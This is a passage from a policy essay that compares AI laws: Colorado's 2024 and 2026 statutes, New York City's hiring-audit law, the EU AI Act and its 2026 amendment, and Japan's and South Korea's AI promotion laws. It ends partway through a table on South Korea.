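Suppose Elena applies to an online lender in Denver for a $15,000 car loan. The lender's software scores her 41 out of 100, and a loan officer sees the score and refuses her. The score is wrong for two reasons. A data broker has mixed up her file with that of someone with the same name who missed several rent payments. The software also marks down applicants from certain ZIP codes, which lowers the scores of Black applicants, including Elena, without making the scores any better at predicting repayment.

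Under the 2024 law, the developer would have had to tell the lender how it had tested the software for bias. The lender would have had to assess the risk of discrimination and check every year that the system was not discriminating. If this had worked, someone would have noticed and fixed the postcode problem before Elena applied, without her ever knowing about it. If she had been refused, she could have learned the main reasons and where the data came from, corrected the rent record and appealed to a person.

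This assumes that the law fully covered her lender. The law treated a bank or credit union as compliant if its regulator already examined it under AI rules that were at least as strict.

Under the 2026 law, Elena can find a notice on the lender's website that it uses such software. Within 30 days of refusing her, the lender must describe the decision and the software's role in it, and tell her how to request the software's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used. She can correct the rent record but cannot demand a correction to her score of 41. She can also ask a person to reconsider the refusal. The reviewer must have training, authority to overturn the decision and access to the main factors behind the score, and must look at primary evidence rather than default to the software's output. This review could well get her the loan. The postcode problem would remain for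 the next applicant, because the law requires nobody to look for it.

Elena also has rights that predate both laws. Federal credit law entitles her to specific reasons for a refusal and, if the lender used a credit bureau's report, to the bureau's name and a chance to dispute errors. SB 26-189 lets a lender send a single letter that meets both federal and state requirements. The new law therefore adds less for Elena than for someone refused a job, because federal law does not generally entitle job applicants to reasons.

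The attorney general's draft rules, published in August as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the explanation to include the main reasons for a refusal, which the statute does not require. A company could not just cite its "internal standards or policies". It would also have to disclose any score it relied on and the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord who charges a larger deposit must tell the tenant that she scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, based on her rental history and credit score.

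Neither law would have required the lender to show that its software improves lending, for example by finding people who would repay but whom loan officers overlook. The 2024 law came closer, since an impact assessment had to state the system's benefits and how the company measured its performance. But the company did not have to reach any particular level of benefit or performance, or publish the assessment.

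### Why the law shrank

Companies objected to the 2024 law mainly because of its cost. Lathrop GPM, a law firm, says businesses criticised its broad risk management duties and impact assessments. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many people in the technology industry feared that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature first delayed the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to a later update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

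Hard figures on cost are scarce, and the best one concerns the narrower law. AFSA (2026), a trade group for consumer lenders, reports that one member expected to spend four to six months and more than $200,000 to comply for employment refusals alone, an area where it makes 10 to 15 covered decisions a year. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. The figure is one company's internal estimate, reported by a group that wants lighter rules, and much of the expense would presumably not recur. But it shows why companies complain about a law that critics call thin. Notices cost little to send, but working out which decisions need one and collecting the information from vendors can cost a lot.

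The 2024 law's definition of a covered system was another problem. A system counted as a "substantial factor" if it assisted in a decision and could alter the outcome, which could describe a lot of office software. According to Mondaq, a Colorado policy work group proposed using "materially influence" instead, as a higher bar. The legislature adopted that term. The new law also excludes a list of ordinary tools, including calculators, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning.

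In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order singled out Colorado's law, suggesting that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, then challenged the law in federal court.

According to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on April 27, 2026, blocking enforcement of the 2024 law while the litigation continued. Such an order temporarily preserves the status quo without deciding whether a law is valid. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the 2024 law over the summer. The lawsuit was still pending when Polis signed the replacement 17 days after the court order, and Davis Wright Tremaine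 warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the lawsuit could delay the new law too.

It is hard to say how much each kind of pressure contributed. Lawmakers had postponed the 2024 law eight months before the court order, so they were already having doubts. The lawsuit and the approaching start date probably made it harder to postpone the decision again. No company ever had to comply with the law's requirements for reasonable care, risk programmes and impact assessments, so the repeal is not evidence that these measures fail to prevent discrimination.

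### When software "materially influences" a decision

All of Elena's rights under the new law depend on whether the software "materially influenced" the decision to refuse her. Under the statute, the software's output must both be more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The legislature let the attorney general clarify this test by rule, and in August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions.

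- Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It can still count when other factors mattered more.
- Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a substantial one. It may fall below the line if independent information played a significantly larger role.

Elena's loan officer might see her score of 41, spend twenty minutes on her payslips and bank statements, and refuse her mostly because of her existing debts. Standard 1 would cover the refusal because the score's role was not trivial. Under Standard 2, the lender could argue that the payslips and statements played a much larger role. If the lender is right, it owes her no notice, explanation or human review under this law. The lender would also be the first to judge whether Standard 2 applies, and she would probably never learn that it had done so.

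The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) also concluded that, of the two versions, Standard 2 would make it easier for companies to argue that a technology is outside the law. Standard 2's factors include whether the decision-maker understands the subject, reviewed other information and had authority to change the result. California's new rules, which also take effect on January 1, have a similar test for human involvement. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California covers only systems that substantially replace human decisions, while Colorado's statute also includes tools that guide or assist them. Standard 2 therefore moves Colorado some way toward a narrower law than its legislature passed.

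Both versions presume that software materially influenced a decision if it produced something like a score or recommendation about a person, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision was consistent with it. The company can rebut this presumption.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, wants to remove the part about consistency. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argues that this part confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption. The Chamber says this would discourage companies from paying for careful human review.

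Agreement between a loan officer and a software tool is weak evidence that the software influenced the officer. Suppose each makes the right call on 90 percent of applications and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree 82 percent of the time (both right on 81 percent, both wrong on 1 percent) even if the officer never saw the software's output.

But the presumption also determines who has to produce evidence. The lender knows what the officer read and can record it, while Elena knows only that she was refused. If she or the attorney general had to prove influence from the start, many companies could avoid the law by keeping poor records. A reasonable rule would keep the presumption but let companies rebut it easily with records made at the time.

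The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, takes the other side. In July, before the draft appeared, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay supported the statute's definition of "materially influence" and urged a broad reading of "consequential decision" in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026). They said a decision should not fall outside the law because a person acts as a final "rubber stamp". They also wanted explanations specific enough for people to tell whether wrong data had affected them.

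An interim draft dated October 6 was a compromise that adopted Standard 2, which the Chamber and AFSA had wanted, but kept the presumption. According to Crenshaw, companies can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that they consistently applied a fixed cut-off or that someone independently reviewed substantial information.

The interim draft would also require companies to name each source of personal data, including data brokers. The Chamber says this is unworkable for companies with many vendors and wants them to disclose only categories of sources. If a company disclosed only "a data broker," Elena would not know whom to ask to separate her file from her namesake's.

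Neither side was satisfied at the public hearing on October 26. According to EPIC, its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The department had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, the day the duties begin.

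### What New York learned from notices and audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated AI software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs and promotions since 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

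The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same ratio as in disparate-impact cases. The local law sets no failing score, so an employer could publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool, although anyone suing under discrimination law could use that ratio as evidence. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, two of the three grounds in Mobley's lawsuit against Workday.

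In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied the first months of New York City's Local Law 144. For the study, 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

These figures are consistent with widespread violations but cannot prove them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets this test and does not have to disclose its decision. An employer that posts nothing may have no tool, have one that falls outside the definition or be breaking the law. The study's title refers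 to this ambiguity.

The compliance rate therefore depends on a number that nobody outside the companies knows. If all 18 employers that posted audits had to do so, the possibilities include these:

| Share of the 391 employers with a covered tool | Employers that had to post | Share of those that posted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 90% |
| 20% | 78 | 23% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |

The study shows that the law gave job seekers little information, since they could find an audit at fewer than one in twenty of these employers. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, the usual warning line. The tools may be fair, or, as Wright and colleagues point out, employers with worse results may have used their discretion to conclude that the law did not cover them.

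In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, so a difference in samples cannot explain the gap. The auditors did not rule on whether these instances were violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate.

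The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Operators at 311, the city's helpline, misdirected 75 percent of auditors' test calls about hiring tools. A better helpline alone would not bring in many more complaints, because applicants often cannot tell that software scored them, as in the Workday case.

Colorado's new law has some of the same weaknesses. Companies will judge for themselves whether their software materially influences decisions, and Standard 2 makes it easier for them to conclude that it does not. But Colorado's test is broader than New York's, since it would still cover a score that counts as much as an interview. The presumption would help an investigator who finds a score in a file, but it would not help anyone discover which companies have stayed silent.

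### The reply for a narrower law

A defender of the 2026 law can say that modest duties that someone enforces are better than ambitious ones that nobody can enforce. The attorney general can show that Elena's lender sent no explanation by using the date of her refusal and the absence of any explanation in her file. Under the original law, his office would have needed experts to test the software, and would then have had to argue what a careful lender would have done, to show that the lender failed to take reasonable care. New York's experience weakens this defense somewhat. Posting an audit is also a simple duty, but the city still missed most of the apparent problems, which suggests that even simple duties need an enforcer that looks for violations.

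Colorado has budgeted little for oversight. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job. AFSA's member expects to spend more than four times as much on compliance in one part of its business. Until 2030, the attorney general must also usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. This makes sense for honest mistakes under a new law, but it also lets a company wait for a warning before acting, as long as it can plausibly say it did not know about the violation.

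Disclosure may do more good by supporting lawsuits under general statutes. Under SB 26-189, individuals cannot sue over a missing notice, but they keep their existing rights, and using the technology is no defence to discrimination. EPIC and its allies argue that anyone bringing a discrimination claim will need the kind of information these disclosures contain. Once Elena knows the software's name, a lawyer can look for other people it scored, including customers of other lenders.

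The new law also settles whether a software developer can be liable for discrimination, a question that took up much of Mobley's first 17 months in court. In a case under Colorado's discrimination laws, the developer and the deployer may both be liable, each according to its share of the fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as intended and the software materially influenced the decision. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other.

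These provisions still don't give Elena the evidence that a disparate-impact claim needs most. The claim requires selection rates for whole groups, and her letter would describe only her own refusal. The lender might not have those rates either, because federal rules generally bar lenders from asking car loan applicants about their race. An impact assessment under the 2024 law might have led the lender to estimate them. But that law exempted assessments given to the attorney general from public records requests, and handing them over did not waive legal privilege. The 2024 law would therefore have created more evidence than the new law does, but Elena would not have had access to much of it.

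Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement cases the office filed and how many companies received time to fix violations. That requirement expires with the cure period on January 1, 2030, so the law guarantees only two reports. The reports do not have to include an estimate of how many companies decided that the law did not apply to them.

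## The EU AI Act: one law for every sector

The EU AI Act covers hiring software, lifts, chatbots and police cameras in a single law. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes it as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The law applies to companies outside Europe if they sell AI in Europe or if people there use the AI's output. It exempts AI used purely for military or national security purposes and AI built solely for scientific research.

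Colorado's new law mainly helps people after a company has refused them. The EU Act puts most of its duties on the developer, which it calls the provider and which must meet most of them before selling the system. But the EU has postponed the heaviest duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so nobody knows yet how well they work.

### How the Act sorts AI

The Commission describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The full scheme also has two ways for a system to count as high-risk and separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

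| Category | Example | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | Scoring people's social behaviour and penalising them in unrelated settings | Do not sell or use it | February 2, 2025 |
| High-risk: listed use | Software that ranks CVs | A full set of duties before and after sale | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk: regulated product | Software that decides when a lift must stop | The same duties, alongside the product's own safety rules | August 2, 2028 |
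| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output | August 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose AI model | A large language model | Document the model; for the most powerful, also assess and reduce serious risks | August 2, 2025 |
| Everything else | A spam filter | Nothing specific | – |

One system can fall into several categories. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, has both transparency duties and high-risk duties.

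The Act bans practices such as manipulating people into harmful decisions, predicting crimes from personality profiles alone, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It also covers social scoring and emotion recognition, which Hartzog wants lawmakers to ban outright. But the ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety reasons.

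An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a listed EU product safety law, and that law requires an outside assessment before the product goes on sale. A system can also be high-risk if it is meant for a listed use, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring or decisions about public benefits.

A developer can argue that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The exemption never covers software that profiles people, but it would probably cover software that only converts CVs to a standard format.

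This test resembles Colorado's, but a developer that claims the EU exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Employers in New York City, by contrast, can decide that the city's hiring law does not cover them and need not tell anyone.

The last category is the largest, since the Commission says most AI systems pose little or no risk. Like all other companies that develop or use AI, those in this category still have one general duty, to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

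### A hiring tool on its way to market

Suppose a company in Ghent develops software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Hiring is a listed use and the tool profiles people, so it is high-risk. From December 2027, the company would have to do the following:

1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable".
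2. Train and test the tool on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, look for bias that could lead to discrimination, and take measures against any it finds.
3. Write a technical file that shows how the tool complies, and make the tool keep automatic logs.
4. Give employers instructions that state the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks.
5. Design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its output, override it and stay alert to the temptation to trust it too much.
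6. Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
7. Set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures and named responsibilities for all of this work.
8. Assess whether the tool complies, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark that EU law uses for compliant products, and register the tool.
9. Monitor the tool after sale, report serious incidents, and fix or withdraw it if it stops complying.

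The company does the assessment in step 8 itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The company must keep the file for ten years, and a regulator can ask for it. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

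As a guardrail, this goes well beyond the American laws. Step 2 would require someone to look for a problem like the ZIP code bias in Elena's credit score. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they cannot find or correct bias any other way, whereas Elena's lender could not ask about her race.

The file in step 3 would also help with the shortage of evidence that Derek Mobley's lawyers have faced. National bodies that enforce discrimination law can get documents that companies keep under the Act by asking the regulator. A European applicant still could not demand the Ghent company's file herself under the Act, so she would depend on an equality body deciding to request it.

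### Who decides what is "appropriate"

None of the nine steps sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum risk. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the warehouse jobs and 100 of them would do the work well. The company can make its tool generous or strict.

| Setting | Good applicants put forward | Unsuitable applicants put forward | Applicants sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 80 of 100 | 70 of 900 | 91% |
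| Strict | 50 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 94% |
| Reject everyone | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% |

The strict setting is the most accurate by this measure, but it rejects half the good applicants. Rejecting everyone scores almost as well as the generous setting. An employer with two recruiters might reasonably prefer the strict setting, while most good applicants would prefer the generous one. The Act requires the company to declare the system's accuracy and the metric it used, but does not specify which metric to use or what score is good enough.

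The rule on risk is just as open to interpretation. The developer must reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify who decides this. The developer runs the risk management system, so it decides first, and a regulator may disagree later. The system also covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so the developer does not have to consider whether an employer should use software to rank people at all.

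The definitions have a similar effect. Osborne Clarke's text defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its "intended purpose", the use its developer intends. If the Ghent company says its tool finds applicants who resemble an employer's longest-serving workers, the tool performs well when it finds them. The Act does not require anyone to check whether those people are better at the job, or whether the employer would have found them anyway.

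Legislators had a good reason to write the rules this way, because no single accuracy figure could suit both AI used in lifts and AI that screens CVs. Since the 1980s, the EU has regulated many products by setting broad requirements in law and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. This works well for questions that engineers can test, such as how much weight a lift cable should hold. But how many good applicants a tool may wrongly reject is partly a question of fairness, and engineers have no special authority to answer it.

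### Two missed deadlines and one standard

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. If a developer follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must prove compliance another way.

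According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to develop standards on high-risk AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management systems, and were still developing the rest.

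That standard covers step 7, how a company organises its work. It may well make the company more careful, but a company with excellent procedures can still choose the strict setting. The questions about accuracy and acceptable risk remain open for now, and even finished standards may give a method for choosing a threshold rather than a number.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. The European Parliament notes that following the code does not give developers the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

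In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union blames late standards and the slow creation of national authorities for making the Act's compliance burden "heavier than expected". A company that does not know what "appropriate" means has to guess, and it may pay consultants to help. A vague duty can therefore cost more to meet than a precise one, even if it is less strict.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

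The European Parliament approved the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on June 16, 2026, and the Council, which represents the national governments, followed on June 29. The two institutions signed it on July 8, the Official Journal published it on July 24, and it entered into force on July 27. Several adoption dates are in circulation, including May 29 in Parliament's timeline, but the text in the Official Journal shows that May 29 is wrong.

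The vote in Parliament was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the press release European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The main changes are:

- The duties for listed uses now start on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.
- Two new prohibitions took effect on December 2, 2026. They cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material.
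- Software that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.
- AI in machinery moves from the Act's direct control to the EU's machinery law.
- For other regulated products, the Commission can limit particular duties where sector law already protects people at least as well. It must specify those cases by August 2, 2027.
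- Companies must support AI literacy among their staff. The original Act told them to ensure a sufficient level of it, as far as they could.
- The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, becomes the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines.

The new prohibitions took effect less than five months after the amendment was signed, while the high-risk duties will start more than three years after the Act became law. A ban on a named practice needs much less technical preparation than a duty to be accurate enough. But the bans share some of the duties' open wording. A developer whose image generator could foreseeably produce such material breaks the ban only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

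The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. This less prominent provision may matter as much as the new dates. If the Ghent company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without following the nine steps. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but it gives companies a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

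### Looking for public benefit in the text

Most of the Act concerns harm, but several provisions mention good that AI might do.

| Provision | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Article 1) | Uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, protection from harm, and innovation | No company directly, though courts can use it to interpret the rest |
| Changes to the high-risk list (Article 7) | The likely benefit of a system to individuals or society | The Commission, which must consider it |
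| Accessibility (Article 16) | Access for people with disabilities | Developers of high-risk systems |
| Sandboxes (Articles 57 and 59) | Supervised testing, and reuse of personal data for AI in the public interest | Governments must provide a sandbox; companies can choose whether to apply |
| Standards on energy (Article 40) | Use of energy and other resources | The Commission, which must request them |
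| Codes of conduct (Article 95) | Environmental impact, inclusive design and similar aims | Officials must encourage them; no company has to join |

Only the accessibility rule requires a company to give the public something beyond protection from harm. The Ghent company would have to make its tool comply with two existing EU accessibility directives. A blind recruiter, for example, would benefit, but legislators had already set this goal in other laws, and the Act extends it to high-risk AI.

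Article 7 requires the Commission to weigh the harm alongside the size and likelihood of the benefit when it considers adding a use to the high-risk list. A large expected benefit is presumably a reason to leave the use off the list, which would spare its developers the heavier duties without anyone having to show that the benefit occurred.

The Act's sandbox rules come closest to steering AI toward public benefit. In the EU's regulatory sandboxes, companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. Data protection law normally limits the reuse of personal data collected for another purpose. Article 59 allows such reuse inside a sandbox for AI that serves a substantial public interest in certain fields, including public health, environmental protection, energy, transport safety and public services. The developer must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not work, and must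 delete the personal data afterwards.

This makes some versions of product B, which has the large public benefit, easier to build. A hospital group that wants to detect a disease earlier gets access to data that an advertising company would not. But the provision only helps those who already want to build such a system and lack the data, and it gives them no money or customers. The amendment also gave every country an extra year, until August 2, 2027, to have a working sandbox.

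The voluntary codes have the widest aims. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists extra commitments that companies can make, including environmental sustainability, attention to vulnerable people, diverse development teams, and a role for trade unions and consumer groups in design. Another law firm, CMS, explains that a code should have clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress, and that the Commission must review how well the codes work within two years of the Act's application and every three years after that.

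A company that signs such a code and ignores it does not break the Act. The codes may still have some influence, because customers can ask for them and rivals can copy them. But the companies most likely to sign are those that find the commitments easy to meet or would have kept them anyway.

The Act requires the Commission to request standards for reducing the energy that high-risk systems consume over their lifetime and for developing general-purpose models energy-efficiently. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, notes that the Commission sent its standards request in May 2023, many months before legislators finished the Act. Even if standards bodies write good energy standards, companies will not have to follow them.

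### Guardrails or leashes

Some scholars see open wording as a strength. Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules. They say regulation works by generalising, so it suits a stable class of products whose problems people understand. AI includes skin cancer detectors, film recommenders and language models with many uses, and any of them can change after new training. Regulators also tend to know less about these systems than developers do.

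One of their examples is a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still discriminate through ZIP codes, as in Elena's case. If the ban also stops developers from using data on race to test for discrimination, it makes that discrimination harder to find.

They use "guardrail" more narrowly than most people in this debate, to mean a fixed rule that prescribes or forbids particular designs, actions or results. Their alternative is a "leash", a duty to manage risk. The company has to look for hazards, plan for them and keep people in charge from training through testing, but it chooses the methods. Lawyers call this management-based regulation.

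The EU Act contains both guardrails and leashes. Coglianese and Crum treat its prohibitions and its rule on the statistical properties of training data as guardrails. The training data rule is a debatable example, because the Act only requires "appropriate" statistical properties and leaves the developer to work out what they are. The risk management and quality management systems in steps 1 and 7 are clearly leashes.

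A leash works only if the person holding it pays attention, and a case in their own article shows how that can fail. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her. The human driver who was there to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. The Act's human oversight rules are meant to address this problem by requiring designs that help people notice when they are relying too much on the machine, but no design can guarantee that a recruiter with 400 CVs to read will look closely at the ones ranked last.

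*Leashes* does more to explain than to fix the thinness of general AI law, which contains little about what AI should achieve. If AI is too varied for legislators to set fixed limits on harm, it is also too varied for them to set goals that fit every use. They can require every company to manage risk, because every system has some, but the company still decides what its system is for. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a harmless tool that benefits nobody leaves the company with nothing to manage.

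Management duties could cover benefits as well as harms. A law could require an employer to state the improvement it expects from a hiring tool, such as fewer people leaving within six months, then measure the result and publish it. Officials would not need to know in advance which tool was best, which partly answers Easterbrook's doubts about their knowledge. However, employers might set easy targets, and they would have more paperwork. The Act's voluntary codes, which include objectives and indicators, already resemble this idea.

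Coglianese and Crum also accept that fixed performance tests make sense for AI with a narrow, well-defined task. They would expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other car brake. This concession supports the critics of general law, because it means that a law covering a single use with an agreed purpose can specify what AI should achieve. Such tests are much harder to write for a language model that people use for everything from poetry to tax returns.

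### Too many duties, or too many gaps

Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She sees the 2026 amendment as a missed chance to fix this, because its changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave the EU more time.

The text partly supports her view. The amendment kept all twelve of the Act's obligations for developers of high-risk systems, including all thirteen parts of the quality management system. Smaller companies get simpler forms and lighter procedures, but the Ghent company would still have to take the same nine steps, sixteen months later. However, "cosmetic" seems too strong for a manufacturer of industrial robots, since the Act's duties will now apply to it through a different law.

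Her complaint is compatible with the criticism that the Act is thin, but it calls for a different reform. Cutting the duties would save the company money, but it would make useful tools more likely only where compliance costs had kept them off the market. That could happen, particularly to small developers. A charity that wanted to build a tool for matching refugees to jobs would face much the same duties as a large software company.

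Defenders of the Act reply that common rules prevent gaps between sectors. The Commission considers existing legislation "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI, partly because people often cannot find out why a system made a decision. In the amendment's preamble, the European Union lists risks that AI poses in any field, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, and attacks by outsiders. A law on lifts, for example, may cover cables and brakes but not tampering with training data.

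This defence is strongest where no sector regulator exists. Lifts, toys and boats had safety laws and assessors before the Act. Hiring software needed no approval before it went on sale in the EU, so without a cross-sector law the Ghent company would mostly face discrimination and data protection law. For lifts, the Act adds AI-specific checks to an existing system, and some may repeat what sector law already requires. The new power to limit duplicate duties is a response to that problem. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) names medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft among the sectors this power could affect.

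The treatment of machinery shows how far the EU will adapt the Act to a sector. The EU calls this change a move to a "sectoral approach" and justifies it by the specific nature of machinery. But the Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery law. These must reflect the requirements in the Act and apply by August 2, 2028, to avoid a legal gap. Cars and aircraft were already under a similar arrangement. In these fields, the Act is a template for sector laws, which can adapt its general duties to a particular machine. The template covers safety and rights, so a sector regulator that wanted AI to achieve something more would have to add that goal itself.

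Defenders can also reply to critics that the EU pursues public benefit outside the Act. The European Commission presents the Act as one part of a wider package that includes an action plan for AI, measures to support innovation, and "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. A government can reasonably set limits in one law and use its budget to pursue its ambitions. The practical drawback is that the Ghent company must follow the Act to sell its tool in Europe but can ignore the rest of the package unless it wants something from it.

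## Japan and South Korea: laws that promote AI

Japan and South Korea have written their ambitions for AI into national AI laws, while the EU pursues most of its own outside the AI Act. The Japanese and South Korean laws each contain more provisions for promoting AI than for limiting it, so the complaint that general AI law only forbids things does not apply to them. But promoting AI is the same as governing it for public benefit only if more AI reliably leaves people better off, whatever the AI does.

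### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament approved its AI promotion law in May 2025, and all of it was in force by September 1. In the purpose clause, translated in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), legislators describe AI as a fundamental technology for the country's economy and society, and say the law is meant to improve citizens' lives and help the economy develop soundly. They expect good use of AI to make public offices and businesses more efficient and to create new industries. The law's principles also state that Japan should keep the ability to develop AI itself, partly for national security.

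The Act gives almost everyone something to do.

| Who | What the Act asks of them |
|---|---|
| National government | Adopt a plan, write guidelines, open large computers and data sets to researchers and companies, and use AI in its own work |
| Universities and research institutes | Try to develop AI, spread the results and train experts |
| Companies | Try to become more efficient and create new industries by using AI actively; cooperate with government measures |
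| Citizens | Try to deepen their understanding of AI and their interest in it |

The Act's only firm duty on companies is to cooperate, but it does not define cooperation or penalise refusal. If a company's note-taking app for clinics leaked patients' records, the government could study the leak, advise the company and improve its own guidelines. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), it could also publicly disclose noncompliance. The Act does not mention naming companies, so this power presumably rests on a phrase that allows "other necessary measures". Any fine would have to come from another statute, such as Japan's data protection law.

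The national plan must contain a basic policy, government measures and whatever else is needed to carry them out. A headquarters made up of the prime minister and the other ministers drafts the plan, and the Cabinet approves it, as it first did in December 2025. The Act requires the government to publish the plan but does not require it to set targets, choose priority fields or report whether the plan worked.

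Japan's Cabinet Office says in its *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* that the aim is for Japan to become "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". This would benefit betting companies as well as hospitals. The law's effect will also be hard to judge, because companies can't be fined under it, which leaves no record of fines to examine, and because Japanese companies have many other reasons to adopt AI.

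### South Korea's support and duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as the first cross-sector AI law to be fully implemented. The Act's purpose, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), is to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life while strengthening national competitiveness.

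The list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows where the emphasis lies. Seventeen articles concern the development of AI and the AI industry. They cover training data, start-ups, small companies, skilled workers, data centres and regional clusters, among other things. Ten articles concern ethics and trust, and only five of those impose firm duties on companies. One of the five makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. The others cover these kinds of AI:

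| Kind of AI | Main duties |
|---|---|
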